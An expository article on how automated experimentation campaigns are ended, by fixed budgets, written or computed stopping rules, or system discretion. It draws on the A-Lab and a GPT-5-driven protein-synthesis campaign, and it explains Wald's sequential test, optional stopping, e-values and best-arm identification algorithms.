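# Fixed budgets, open-ended campaigns and self-chosen stopping in automated experimentation

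## How an experimental campaign can end

In automated experimentation, software chooses experiments, runs them through robots or computers, and uses the results to choose the next ones. A campaign is a series of such experiments aimed at one question. People can fix a campaign's length beforehand, write a rule that ends it once the results meet some condition, or let the system that picks the experiments decide when to stop. Some campaigns run until a person switches them off. The choice affects what the campaign costs and how far people can trust its answer.

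Two laboratory runs of the 2020s ended in different ways. The published record shows exactly what ended each campaign in one run, but it is hard to tell what ended the other.

### The A-Lab: until it works or the recipes run out

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 17-day run. The researchers chose 57 target compounds that calculations predicted to be stable, or nearly so. For each target, models trained on published syntheses proposed up to five starting recipes. Robots mixed the ingredients, heated them in a furnace and analyzed the product by X-ray diffraction, which identifies crystals by how they scatter X-rays. If no starting recipe gave a powder that was more than half target compound,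 an algorithm called ARROWS3 proposed new ones, using calculated reaction energies and the reactions the laboratory had already recorded.

Work on a target stopped when the target made up more than half of the product, or when no recipe remained to try. This rule did not fix the number of experiments or days, and each of the 57 campaigns had its own length. Together they used 353 recipes, and 36 campaigns produced their target.

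Szymanski and colleagues describe one success in detail, the synthesis of the calcium iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉. Four starting recipes, heated to 1,100 °C, gave glassy samples containing little of the target. At 800 °C, all four formed the same two intermediate compounds, which left almost no energy to drive the final reaction (0.008 electronvolts per atom). ARROWS3 then proposed two more sets of ingredients. One behaved like the first four. The other formed a different intermediate, which left nearly ten times as much energy for the final reaction, and at 1,000 °C it gave a powder that was 75 per cent target. The campaign ended there, with no attempt to increase the yield.

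The laboratory recorded its campaign to make a barium compound, BaGdCrFeO₆, as a failure after no distinct route remained to try. The five sets of ingredients fell into two groups according to what formed at low temperature. ARROWS3 tested one set from each group at 800 °C, found products much like those at 1,000 °C, and skipped 900 °C as redundant.

Skipping experiments gives the software some control over the campaign's length. For the target CaTiNiP₂O₉, the available ingredients allowed 18 combinations at four temperatures, or 72 experiments. Earlier results had shown that calcium hydroxide decomposes to calcium oxide below 700 °C, so the software ruled out every combination containing it, which left 48 experiments. It also skipped many of those once it emerged that every combination led to one of two dead ends. People wrote the stopping rule, but the software's inferences determined when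 "no recipes left" became true. If one of those inferences were wrong, the campaign would end too early, and the rule includes no check for such an error.

"No recipes left" also meant no recipes left that the A-Lab could carry out. Slow reactions accounted for 11 of the failures. The researchers retried those 11 targets, using hotter furnaces for some and regrinding by hand and reheating for others, and two of them formed.

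The rule's success condition depends on reading the diffraction pattern correctly. The original paper claimed 41 compounds from 58 targets, but Chemistry World reported on a critique that found no new materials among them. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the patterns by hand. They dropped one compound that had got into the training data by mistake, confirmed 36 of the other 40 reported successes, and judged four inconclusive. For those four, the campaign may have stopped without making the target compound. They also explained that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

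### OpenAI and Ginkgo: six rounds

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a robotic laboratory in Boston, tried to produce a fluorescent test protein at the lowest cost per gram. They used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals, without living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the process in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. In each round, GPT-5, OpenAI's large language model released in August 2025, designed plates of 78 different mixtures each, robots ran the plates, and the measurements went back to GPT-5 for the next round. After six rounds in six months, the best mixture produced the protein at $422 per gram, compared with a published record of $698.

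GPT-5 chose the mixtures, and people made most of the other decisions. The team set a target number of designs for each round, and the rounds ranged from 32 plates to 146. During the campaign, the team also reformulated stock solutions to reduce noise, bought reagents GPT-5 had suggested, and switched to a new DNA template and a better cell extract. From the fourth round, it gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access and the preprint that reported the existing record. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty described a similar division of labour to Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, in which humans set the objective and the guardrails and GPT-5 handled the details of experimental design.

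OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) has only one sentence relevant to who ended the campaign: "We repeated that cycle six times." In their main text, Smith and colleagues give no planned number of rounds, no stopping condition and no reason for ending after the sixth round.

The results don't show why the campaign stopped after six rounds either. The best cost per gram fell in every round, and the team expected that more optimisation could bring further gains. The A-Lab would have stopped at the first success, but this team ran two more rounds after GPT-5's mixtures beat the record for that plate format in the fourth. Perhaps six rounds was the plan, or perhaps the money or the robot time ran out. There is no sign that GPT-5 could have ended or extended the run.

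The size of the run is uncertain too. Smith and colleagues count 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures across the six rounds, but also report "over 580" plates and 36,000 mixtures in total. If they had announced a budget beforehand, readers could have checked these figures against it.

### What a result changes

An experiment here is one trial whose result can inform the next choice. For example, suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its equipment can make a compound. If it can, each new recipe has a 40 per cent chance of working; otherwise, every recipe fails.

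The first recipe fails. That could have happened in two ways:

- the compound is within reach and the recipe was unlucky: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30
- the compound is out of reach: 0.5 × 1 = 0.50

The probability that the compound is within reach is now 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50), or 37.5 per cent. A second failure lowers it to about 26 per cent and a third to about 18. Each of these figures comes from a posterior, which is the set of probabilities of the possible answers given the results so far.

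Before heating anything, the laboratory could also have calculated how much it expected to learn. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, and a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers has one bit. The first recipe had a 0.2 probability of working, which would leave no uncertainty, and a 0.8 probability of failing, which would leave about 0.95 bits. The average remaining uncertainty was therefore about 0.76 bits, so the expected information gain was about 0.24 bits. The recipe failed, which removed only about 0.05 bits.

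A policy is a rule that maps the current state of knowledge to the next action. For example, "run whichever experiment has the highest expected information gain" is a greedy policy, meaning that it picks the experiment that looks best for the next step alone. "Best" can refer to information, yield or cost. Greedy policies take little compute and often work well, but they go wrong when an experiment is valuable mainly for what it makes possible later.

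ARROWS3 is built to handle one such case. After a recipe fails, it proposes heating the same ingredients to a temperature 300 °C lower to see which intermediate compounds form, and so which ingredients to replace. A policy that chose experiments only for the yield of the next powder would be unlikely to propose this one.

### Five arrangements

A policy may have "stop" among its actions, or it may only choose experiments, in which case something else ends the campaign. The table sorts the ways a campaign can end by who sets the stopping rule and who applies it.

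| Arrangement | Who sets the rule | Who applies it | Can the system change the length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | People, before the start | A counter, a clock or a person | Neither shorten nor lengthen |
| Stopping rule written in advance by people | People, before the start | Software, mechanically | Neither at will; the results decide, under the rule |
| Stopping rule computed or learned by the system, under a hard cap | People set the goal and the cap; the system works out the rule | The system | Can shorten; can lengthen only up to the cap |
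| Stopping at the system's discretion | Nobody, beyond a general instruction to finish the task | The system, case by case | Can do both, within any outside limit on time or money |
| No planned end | People, by an instruction to keep going | Whoever halts the run from outside | Cannot shorten while it follows the instruction; has no end to postpone |

A laboratory with a fixed budget of 30 experiments runs all 30. If 30 is instead a hard cap, the laboratory may stop earlier, for example after four, but it cannot run more than 30.

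Written and computed stopping rules differ in what people have to specify. With a written rule, people specify the stopping condition itself, such as the powder being more than half target, and anyone with the results could check by hand whether it has been met. With a computed rule, people specify the value of a good outcome and the cost of an experiment, and the system calculates when continuing is no longer worthwhile. The resulting threshold may surprise them, but they can inspect it or test it in simulation before the campaign starts. A system that stops at its own discretion may have no such threshold to examine.

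The A-Lab had a written stopping rule, though its software decided which recipes still counted as untried. The OpenAI–Ginkgo run is harder to classify. If the team planned six rounds, it had a fixed budget. If the team decided after each round whether to continue, it was closer to an open-ended campaign that people eventually halted. In either case, people rather than GPT-5 decided when the run ended.

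### Planning ahead and controlling the length

A system can plan many steps ahead without controlling how long it runs, and vice versa.

Suppose a laboratory has exactly ten experiments left and a badly calibrated instrument. Calibrating the instrument uses up one of the ten and reveals nothing about the material under study, so a greedy system will never do it. A system that plans ahead may well do it, because calibration makes the other nine measurements more useful. Neither system can change the number of experiments, and the planner relies on that number being fixed, because calibration is worthwhile with ten experiments left but pointless with only one. On the last experiment, a planner and a greedy system with the same goal have no reason to choose differently.

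Suppose the greedy system has no budget and stops as soon as no single experiment looks worth its cost. Every experiment costs 1. A measurement is worth 0.5 before calibration and 4 after it, and calibration alone is worth nothing. The system stops at once because each available step looks like a loss, even though calibrating and then measuring would have cost 2 and returned 4. It had full control over the length of its campaign but used it badly because it evaluated only one step at a time.

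A system needs foresight to stop well, because it has to weigh stopping now against the continuation value, the expected worth of running at least one more experiment and acting well afterwards. But it can plan well without the power to stop. In the protein work, GPT-5 used its notebook entries to propose more than 20 reagents that the laboratory did not yet stock, with reasons for trying them and concentrations to test. Smith and colleagues made the ones they could buy available in later rounds. GPT-5 was therefore planning beyond the next plate, even though it had no reported control over how many plates there would be.

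Suppose two systems choose their experiments equally well, but one has a fixed budget and the other decides for itself when the campaign ends. Is the second system more of an agent, or does it just compute one more quantity?

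## Wald's sequential test and the problem of stopping at will

The best-known rule for ending a campaign early has the software update a number after each experiment and stop when that number passes either of two limits. Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, developed it in 1943 for testing munitions. On average, it needs about half as many experiments as an equally reliable fixed budget. Stopping early without such a rule is a common source of false findings, and statisticians still disagree about whether the decision to stop should affect how people interpret the results.

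### Origin in munitions testing

During the Second World War, the Statistical Research Group at Columbia did calculations for the American armed forces. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis* (2020) quotes at length from a 1950 letter in which W. Allen Wallis, the group's director of research, described the origin of the test. Comparing two kinds of ordnance could mean firing thousands of rounds. An officer told Wallis that a wise and experienced observer would often know after a few hundred that the new kind was much better or much worse, and asked whether a mechanical rule could do the same.

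Inspectors already had a partial answer in double sampling, which the encyclopedia entry *Sequential Analysis* describes. They drew a second sample only if the first was equivocal. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman, who had joined the group, suspected that a test designed from the start for early stopping could beat the best fixed-sample test. They doubted they could do the mathematics quickly enough and took the idea to Wald. He phoned the next day to say that such tests might exist but would probably be less powerful than the existing ones. A day later he phoned again to say that the tests did exist and were more powerful, and that he could tell them how to construct them. The work stayed restricted until near the end of the war. Wald (1945) gave the full theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

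### The running ratio and its two boundaries

Suppose a laboratory's standard process for making a compound works half the time, and someone proposes a change that should raise the success rate to 70 per cent. The laboratory wants to know which of the two rates the changed process has. The probability of wrongly concluding 70 per cent when the true rate is 50 per cent is α, and the probability of wrongly concluding 50 per cent when the true rate is 70 per cent is β. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, left the choice of both risks to the investigator. In this example, both are 5 per cent.

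Wald's test uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the success rate is 0.7, divided by their probability if the rate is 0.5. The ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each failure multiplies it by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. After two successes and a failure, it is 1.4 × 1.4 × 0.6, or about 1.18, which is very slight evidence for 0.7.

Wald's sequential probability ratio test then works as follows:

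- if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, stop and conclude 0.7
- if it falls to β/(1 − α), stop and conclude 0.5
- otherwise, run another trial

With both risks at 5 per cent, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19. Nine successes in a row end the campaign at the upper boundary (1.4⁹ is about 20.7), six failures in a row end it at the lower one, and a mixed record takes longer. The test controls the length of its campaign with one multiplication per trial, so it is an awkward case for the view that such control is enough to make a system an agent.

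The promised error rates follow from how the boundaries are defined. A sequence of results ends at the upper boundary only if it is at least 19 times as probable under a rate of 0.7 as under a rate of 0.5. Adding up all such sequences, the chance of ending at the upper boundary must also be at least 19 times as large under 0.7 as under 0.5. That chance cannot exceed 1 under 0.7, so under 0.5 it cannot exceed 1/19, or about 5.3 per cent. The same argument with the two rates swapped covers the lower boundary.

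The exact formulas come from treating "at least 19 times" as "exactly 19 times". In practice the ratio usually jumps a little past the boundary, as it does with nine straight successes. This excess, called overshoot, makes the test slightly more cautious than it needs to be. One of the two error rates can end up just above its target, but their sum cannot exceed α + β. The argument holds for a campaign of any length, so nobody has to plan the length in advance.

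Overshoot disappears when the two hypotheses mirror each other. Lorden (1980) gives the example of a large box of red and white marbles, with 45 per cent of one colour and 55 per cent of the other. Each red marble raises the ratio by the same factor as a white one lowers it, so the experimenter only has to count marbles and stop when one colour is 11 ahead. Lorden gets the error rate by treating the draws as a gambling game. Suppose the box is 45 per cent red. The player starts with a score of 1, which is multiplied by 55/45 for each red marble and by 45/55 for each white one. The average score stays at 1 throughout, including when the game ends. Since the final score is either (55/45)¹¹, about 9.1, or its inverse, about 0.11, red, the wrong colour, must win 9.9 per cent of the time for the average to be 1.

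### How much the test saves

A laboratory with a fixed budget has to choose a number of trials at which 50 per cent and 70 per cent processes give clearly different counts. The usual normal approximation gives

n = [1.645 × (√(0.5 × 0.5) + √(0.7 × 0.3))]² / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 62

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that cuts off 5 per cent of a bell curve. The laboratory runs 62 trials and concludes 0.7 if at least 38 succeed.

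The sequential test's length varies, but its average is easy to estimate by taking logarithms, which turns the multiplications into additions. The boundaries become +2.944 and −2.944, and each success adds 0.336 while each failure subtracts 0.511.

If the true rate is 0.7, the average step is 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511, or about +0.082. The campaign ends at +2.944 in 95 per cent of cases and at −2.944 in the other 5 per cent, so its average end point is 0.9 × 2.944, or 2.65. Dividing that by the average step gives an average length of about 32 trials. If the true rate is 0.5, the average step is −0.087 and the same calculation gives about 30 trials. Overshoot makes the true averages slightly higher.

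*The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) calculates the saving exactly for a continuous version of the problem, in which evidence arrives as a smooth drift plus random noise. With both error rates at 5 per cent, the average saving is 51 per cent. It grows as the user demands more certainty, from 36 per cent for tests barely better than guessing towards a limit of 75 per cent. The growth is very slow near that limit, and the saving reaches 70 per cent only when the error rate is about two in ten million. These figures assume equal error rates. When a user wants one kind of error to be much rarer than the other, Doerks and colleagues found that the saving can shrink to almost nothing under the hypothesis for which the test takes longer.

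Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whichever hypothesis is true. Wald's earlier argument for this had ignored overshoot, as *Testing randomness* (2019) notes, and the joint paper corrected this omission.

The theorem requires both hypotheses to be simple, meaning that each assigns an exact probability to every possible result. The observations must be independent and follow the same distribution throughout, and the average lengths must exist.

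Most proofs assign a penalty to each trial and each wrong answer, which makes it easiest to see why the conditions matter. Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025) do this for a biased coin in *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio*. Two laboratories may both reach a likelihood ratio of 6, one after 10 trials and the other after 100. If every future trial has the same distribution regardless of the past, they face the same problem, so the same decision is best for both. The best rule can therefore depend only on the ratio, and its boundaries must stay the same as trials accumulate.

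Many automated campaigns break that condition, because the system picks a different experiment each time. The Wald–Wolfowitz proof then fails, but *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) describes later work by the statistician T. L. Lai showing that the test remains close to optimal in many such settings when the permitted error rates are very small. The error guarantee doesn't require the trials to be alike, because the argument from adding up sequences needs only a probability for each result under both hypotheses.

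### Long runs and hard caps

The test takes 30 trials on average, but a campaign can run much longer. In a continuous approximation to the example, roughly one run in ten goes past 62 trials, the length of the fixed test, and there is no upper limit on how long a run can last.

The test can take longer when neither hypothesis is true. If the changed process actually works 60 per cent of the time, successes and failures almost cancel in the running ratio, so it has little tendency to move towards either stopping boundary. The average campaign then lasts about 50 trials, and more than a quarter of campaigns pass 62. Lorden's marble test also takes longer in this situation. It takes 88.2 draws on average with the 45 and 55 per cent boxes, compared with 164 for a fixed sample with the same error rate, but 121 when the box has equal numbers of red and white marbles.

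A laboratory with a limited supply of material will want a hard cap on the number of trials. Statisticians call this truncating the test, and its effect depends on what the laboratory does if the ratio is still between the boundaries at the cap. If it reports the campaign as inconclusive, false conclusions become no more common, but some campaigns end without an answer. If it instead picks whichever hypothesis the ratio favours at that point, a cap of 62 trials in the example adds roughly two percentage points to each error rate.

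Simply cutting the test off is also wasteful. A laboratory with a ratio of 6 and five trials left is in a different position from one with the same ratio and unlimited trials, so fixed boundaries are no longer best, and the boundaries should move closer together as the cap approaches. Lorden studied tests of this kind, which combine pieces of two of Wald's tests to keep the worst-case average length down. In typical applications, they reached about 97 or 98 per cent of the best possible efficiency by that standard.

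### Checking an ordinary test again and again

Most researchers use tests designed for a fixed sample size. Such a test yields a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis (usually that there is no effect) is true. A researcher who declares an effect when the p-value is below 0.05 will be wrong in 5 per cent of the cases where there is no effect. That figure holds when the researcher chooses the sample size beforehand and tests the data once.

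In 1969 Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Beverley Charles Rowe calculated how often a researcher who tests the data after every batch, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, will declare an effect when there is none. This happens in about 14 per cent of studies with up to five equally spaced looks, and in about 19 per cent with up to ten.

Researchers commonly check for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56 per cent admitted doing this. It also quotes the researcher who led a well-known study of "power posing" and later disavowed its conclusion. She said her team ran about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5, checking along the way, and that this seemed at the time like a way to save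 money.

Miller, in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, found at least one framework for A/B tests (experiments in which a website shows different visitors different versions of a page) with code that automatically ends an experiment once the result is significant. Like Wald's stopping rule, this one is written in advance, but its threshold doesn't take the repeated checking into account.

An experimenter can set such a threshold if the number of looks is known. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that, for ten looks, requiring a p-value below 0.0107 at each brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5 per cent. This agrees with Miller's figure for websites, where ten peeks turn a nominal 1 per cent into 5 per cent. But a threshold set for ten looks no longer holds the rate to 5 per cent if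 there is an eleventh, and McPherson wanted the trial's protocol to specify the number and timing of looks.

With no limit on the number of looks, the false-positive rate approaches 100 per cent. The table shows why by comparing the number of successes that would end a campaign when the true success rate is exactly one half. Its last column uses the upper boundary of Wald's test from the example above.

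| Trials so far | Average successes | Enough for p < 0.05 | Enough for Wald's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | about 60 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 500 | about 531 | 607 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | about 5,098 | 6,033 |

Chance alone produces a surplus or shortfall of successes that grows with the square root of the number of trials. The threshold for an ordinary significance test grows at the same pace, so chance fluctuations can reach it however large the sample gets. Each time the sample grows tenfold, the new trials far outnumber the old ones and give the test a nearly independent chance of crossing the threshold. A researcher who keeps sampling long enough will therefore cross it eventually by chance alone. These chances come further and further apart, so the false positive rate rises slowly after the first few looks. Wald's threshold instead grows in proportion to the number of trials, and chance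 fluctuations soon become very unlikely to reach it.

The statistician Frank Anscombe called the practice "sampling to a foregone conclusion". A rule that stops at the first success has a related weakness, even when each experiment tests something new. If a laboratory misreads 2 per cent of failed syntheses as successes and tries up to ten recipes that cannot produce a compound, it has an 18 per cent chance of stopping at a false success. The A-Lab stopped at the first success, and the four doubtful compounds in its corrected results are the kind of error one would expect from this rule.

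### Does the stopping rule belong to the evidence?

A process succeeds nine times and fails three times. Does it work more than half the time?

If the laboratory had planned 12 trials, the p-value is the chance of nine or more successes in 12 at a success rate of one half, which is 299/4096, or 7.3 per cent. If it had planned to continue until the third failure, the p-value is the chance that the third failure takes 12 or more trials, which is 67/2048, or 3.3 per cent. The result is therefore significant at the usual 5 per cent level under the second plan but not under the first, even though the 12 outcomes are the same and the plans differ only in what the laboratory would have done if the outcomes had been different.

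Many statisticians have found this absurd. Under the likelihood principle, the evidence that data provide about a set of hypotheses depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes those data, up to a common factor. Both laboratories get the same likelihood ratio for 0.7 against 0.5, namely 1.4⁹ × 0.6³, or about 4.5, because the stopping rule changes both probabilities by the same factor, which cancels. Leonard Savage, another member of the wartime group at Columbia, became the best-known advocate of this view. In 1963 Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Savage told psychologists that they could properly collect data until they had proved or disproved their point, or until they ran out of time, money or patience. The same year Anscombe (1963), who had named the foregone conclusion, blamed it on significance testing. He argued in *Sequential Medical Trials* that error rates were the wrong concept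 for interpreting experimental data and that the likelihood principle should replace them.

Frequentists, who judge a statistical method by how often it misleads, object that a reader needs to know what results the procedure could have produced. A laboratory that planned to continue until it got a significant result would have got one whether or not the effect was real. They argue that ignoring this plan when interpreting the result removes the only protection for a reader who does not share the laboratory's starting assumptions.

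The strength of the objection depends on the hypotheses. The Bayesian has a good answer when there are two simple hypotheses, such as true rates of 0.5 and 0.7. If a laboratory starts with even odds between them and stops when the posterior probability of 0.7 reaches 95 per cent, it stops when the likelihood ratio reaches 19. This is Wald's upper boundary, so a Bayesian and a frequentist would stop at the same moment. If the true rate is 0.5, at most one campaign in 19 ever reaches that boundary, however long the laboratory persists, so the conclusion is not foregone.

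The answer is weaker when the alternative is vaguer. Suppose a laboratory gives every success rate from 0 to 1 the same prior weight and stops when the central 95 per cent posterior interval excludes one half. In large samples that interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so this rule is nearly the same as repeating a significance test. Even if the true rate is exactly one half, the laboratory is certain to stop eventually, with a 95 per cent interval that lies entirely on one side of it.

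A Bayesian can reply that this prior gave no weight to the rate being exactly one half, and that anyone who considered that a real possibility should have given it some. That is correct, and doing so restores the protection. But the protection then applies only to people whose priors express what they really believe. Ramdas and colleagues accept that planned peeking does no harm to such people. They think the problem arises with default priors, chosen for convenience, when the null hypothesis covers a range of possibilities, and they consider priors that depend on the sample size especially bad. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, describes the general claim that Bayesian evidence is immune to stopping rules as folklore that holds only under specific conditions.

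Automated experimentation often relies on default priors, because the software needs some prior and few people have firm beliefs about thousands of untested mixtures. The likelihood principle may still be a correct account of evidence, but using it to justify letting software choose when to stop requires more support than people usually give.

### E-values: stopping at any moment with errors controlled

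Lorden's gambling game contains the idea behind a more recent approach. A sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets against the null hypothesis. Before each experiment, she chooses a bet that would be fair or unfavourable to her if the null were true. She would then have no reliable way to make money, so the more she accumulates, the stronger the evidence against the null.

An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose average under the null hypothesis is at most 1. An e-process is updated after each observation and is an e-value at every possible stopping time. The likelihood ratio in the success-rate example is an e-process. If the true rate is one half, each trial multiplies the ratio by 1.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, and these factors average exactly 1.

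The guarantee comes from a result that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. Ville's inequality states that, if the null is true, the probability that the sceptic's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α:

P(wealth reaches 1/α at any time) ≤ α

If the sceptic stops betting as soon as she has 20 units, her average final wealth cannot exceed the 1 unit she started with, because no stopping rule makes fair bets profitable on average. If she reached 20 units more than 5 per cent of the time, that average would be above 1, so she can reach 20 at most 5 per cent of the time.

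A laboratory can therefore check its e-process after every experiment, reject the null if the value has reached 20, and keep its false-positive rate at or below 5 per cent. It can stop because it ran out of money, received a grant or lost interest, and it can resume later from where it left off. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* contrasts this with Wald's test, which specifies its stopping rule beforehand. The underlying mathematics was used in the theory of random sequences before it entered statistics, as *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) recounts, and interest among statisticians grew rapidly only from around 2017.

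In the example, the freedom to stop at any time adds only a few trials to Wald's test if the changed process really works 70 per cent of the time. The sceptic's wealth reaches 20 after about 36 trials on average, compared with about 32 for Wald's test and 62 for the fixed sample. If the rate is one half, however, her wealth dwindles and the campaign has no natural end. Wald's test has a lower boundary at which a laboratory can conclude that the change does not help, whereas the sceptic's test can only fail to reject, so someone has to decide when to give up.

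The sceptic also has to bet on a particular rate. If she bets on 0.7 and the truth is 0.6, her wealth tends to shrink by about a quarter of one per cent per trial, although the null is false. Because the swings between trials are much larger than this decline, her wealth will still eventually reach 20 about nine times in ten, but more than a fifth of campaigns would not have reached it after 1,000 trials. A bet on 0.6 would have gained about 2 per cent per trial and reached 20 in about 150. Since she doesn't know the rate, she can divide her starting money among many possible rates. If a tenth of it backs the right one, her wealth is never less than a tenth of what it would have been had she backed only that rate, and steady growth makes up the difference. She can also re-estimate the rate from earlier trials before each new bet. Either way, she must avoid staking everything on one outcome,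 because she cannot recover once her wealth falls to zero.

Dividing the money is mathematically the same as choosing a Bayesian prior over the possible rates, and for a simple null hypothesis the sceptic's wealth equals the Bayes factor, the standard Bayesian measure of how far the data shift the odds. This settles part of the old dispute. If a simple null is true, the Bayes factor against it will reach 20 in at most 5 per cent of cases, whatever the prior and whatever the stopping rule. A poor prior slows the campaign but doesn't make it less trustworthy. Ramdas and colleagues point out that the equivalence fails when the null covers a range of possibilities, which is where the Bayesian defence also had difficulty. E-processes for such cases exist but are harder to construct. In one method, the sceptic plays a separate game against each possibility within the null and reports only her worst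 result.

In a campaign where each experiment depends on earlier results, Ramdas and colleagues allow the system to change the experiment as well as the stopping point, provided each new bet is fair given everything seen so far. The sceptic carries her current wealth into the next experiment, and the gains multiply. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) warns that a researcher can use Ville's inequality to report the highest wealth the sceptic ever had, converted into a p-value, only if the sequence of experiments and bets was laid down in advance. A system that redesigns its experiments along the way has to use the sceptic's current wealth, even if it was once higher.

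The guarantee covers only one sceptic with one purse. If a laboratory runs 20 separate campaigns on useless changes and reports only the best one, the chance that at least one reaches 20 units can be as high as 64 per cent. Research agents that keep whatever scores better are exposed to the same kind of error. Picking the largest of the 20 e-values is not legitimate, but averaging them would be, because an average of e-values is itself an e-value.

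The threshold of 20 limits false positives no matter how long a campaign runs, so it is stricter than necessary for a laboratory that will certainly stop by its hundredth trial. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) works out how much lower the threshold can be for a laboratory that commits to a hard cap. The laboratory may still stop earlier whenever it likes, but if it continues past the cap, it may lose its control over false positives.

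## Finding the best option: a fixed budget against a fixed error rate

Wald's test chooses between two success rates that the laboratory states in advance. More often, a laboratory has several recipes and wants to find the best one without knowing how well any of them works. Statisticians call this problem best-arm identification, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. Each option is an arm, each sample from an arm returns a noisy number, and the aim is to identify the arm with the highest mean.

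When the goal is to find the best option, the rewards collected during sampling don't count. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, contrast a trial for a severe disease, where every patient given the worse treatment is a loss, with a cosmetics test, where the company cares only about the product it sells afterwards.

Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, divide any strategy into a stopping rule, a sampling rule that picks the next option, and a recommendation rule that names the winner. The problem has two standard versions, which differ in how the campaign ends:

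- **Fixed budget:** people set the number of samples, T, and the system tries to make the probability of naming the wrong option as small as possible.
- **Fixed confidence:** people set an error rate, δ, such as 5 per cent. The system must keep its probability of error at or below δ whatever the true means are, and it tries to make the average number of samples as small as possible.

A fixed-confidence system needs more samples because its error guarantee must hold whatever the true means are. It can assume that there is a single best option, but not that this option is well ahead of the others.

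### Successive rejects: spending a fixed budget

Sampling every option equally wastes effort when some of them are plainly bad. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos proposed an algorithm called successive rejects, which divides the budget into rounds and drops one option after each. With K options there are K − 1 rounds, and by the end of round k every surviving option has had this many samples, rounded up:

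(T − K) / [L × (K + 1 − k)], where L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

For four recipes and a budget of 99 samples, L is about 1.58, and the algorithm does the following:

- sample all four recipes 15 times each and drop the one with the lowest average
- sample the remaining three 5 more times each and drop the lowest
- sample the last two 10 more times each and name the one with the higher average

This takes 95 samples, and the other four are a margin for rounding. The two finalists get 30 samples each, compared with 24 or 25 under an equal split. With only two options, the algorithm has none to drop early, so it samples both equally.

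The schedule depends on the total budget from the first round. If the laboratory had 194 samples, every recipe would get 30 before the first rejection. A laboratory that finds more money halfway through a 99-sample campaign has already dropped a recipe after testing 15 samples of it.

For results between 0 and 1, Audibert and colleagues proved that the probability of naming the wrong option is at most

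[K(K − 1)/2] × exp(−(T − K) / (L × H₂))

H₂ measures how hard the problem is. The options are ranked from best to worst, and the rank of each option after the first is divided by the square of its gap to the best. H₂ is the largest result. If one recipe succeeds 70 per cent of the time and three succeed 50 per cent of the time, H₂ is 4/0.2², or 100. The formula then guarantees an error of 5 per cent or less at about 760 samples. At 99 samples it gives a bound above 1, which guarantees nothing, although the real error would be much smaller.

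A laboratory can't use this formula to choose its budget unless it knows H₂, which depends on the gaps it is trying to discover. But the algorithm doesn't need the difficulty as an input. Audibert and colleagues also studied another algorithm, UCB-E, which does need an estimate of it. If the estimate is too high, UCB-E explores too little and can abandon the best option after an unlucky start. An estimate that is too low makes it spend too many samples on bad options.

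### Track-and-stop: holding the error rate

Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, designed an algorithm for the other version, called track-and-stop. After each sample it works through four steps:

1. Estimate each option's mean from its results so far.
2. Compare the leader with every rival. If the evidence is strong enough against all of them, stop and name the leader.
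3. Otherwise, calculate what share of the samples each option should get if the current estimates were correct.
4. Sample the option furthest behind its share. If any option has had fewer than roughly √t of the t samples so far, sample that one instead.

The evidence in step 2 is a likelihood ratio like Wald's, except that the algorithm has to fit both hypotheses to the data. It finds the means that best explain the results if the leader really is at least as good as the rival, and the means that best explain them if it is no better. The logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods is the evidence against that rival. For yes-or-no results, the campaign ends when the smallest of these numbers exceeds

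log(2t(K − 1)/δ)

With four options and a 5 per cent error rate, this threshold is 11.7 after 1,000 samples and 14.0 after 10,000. The algorithm picks the best-fitting means after seeing the data, which overstates the evidence for the leading option, and the rising threshold corrects for this. Wald's boundaries are constant because he fixed both hypotheses beforehand.

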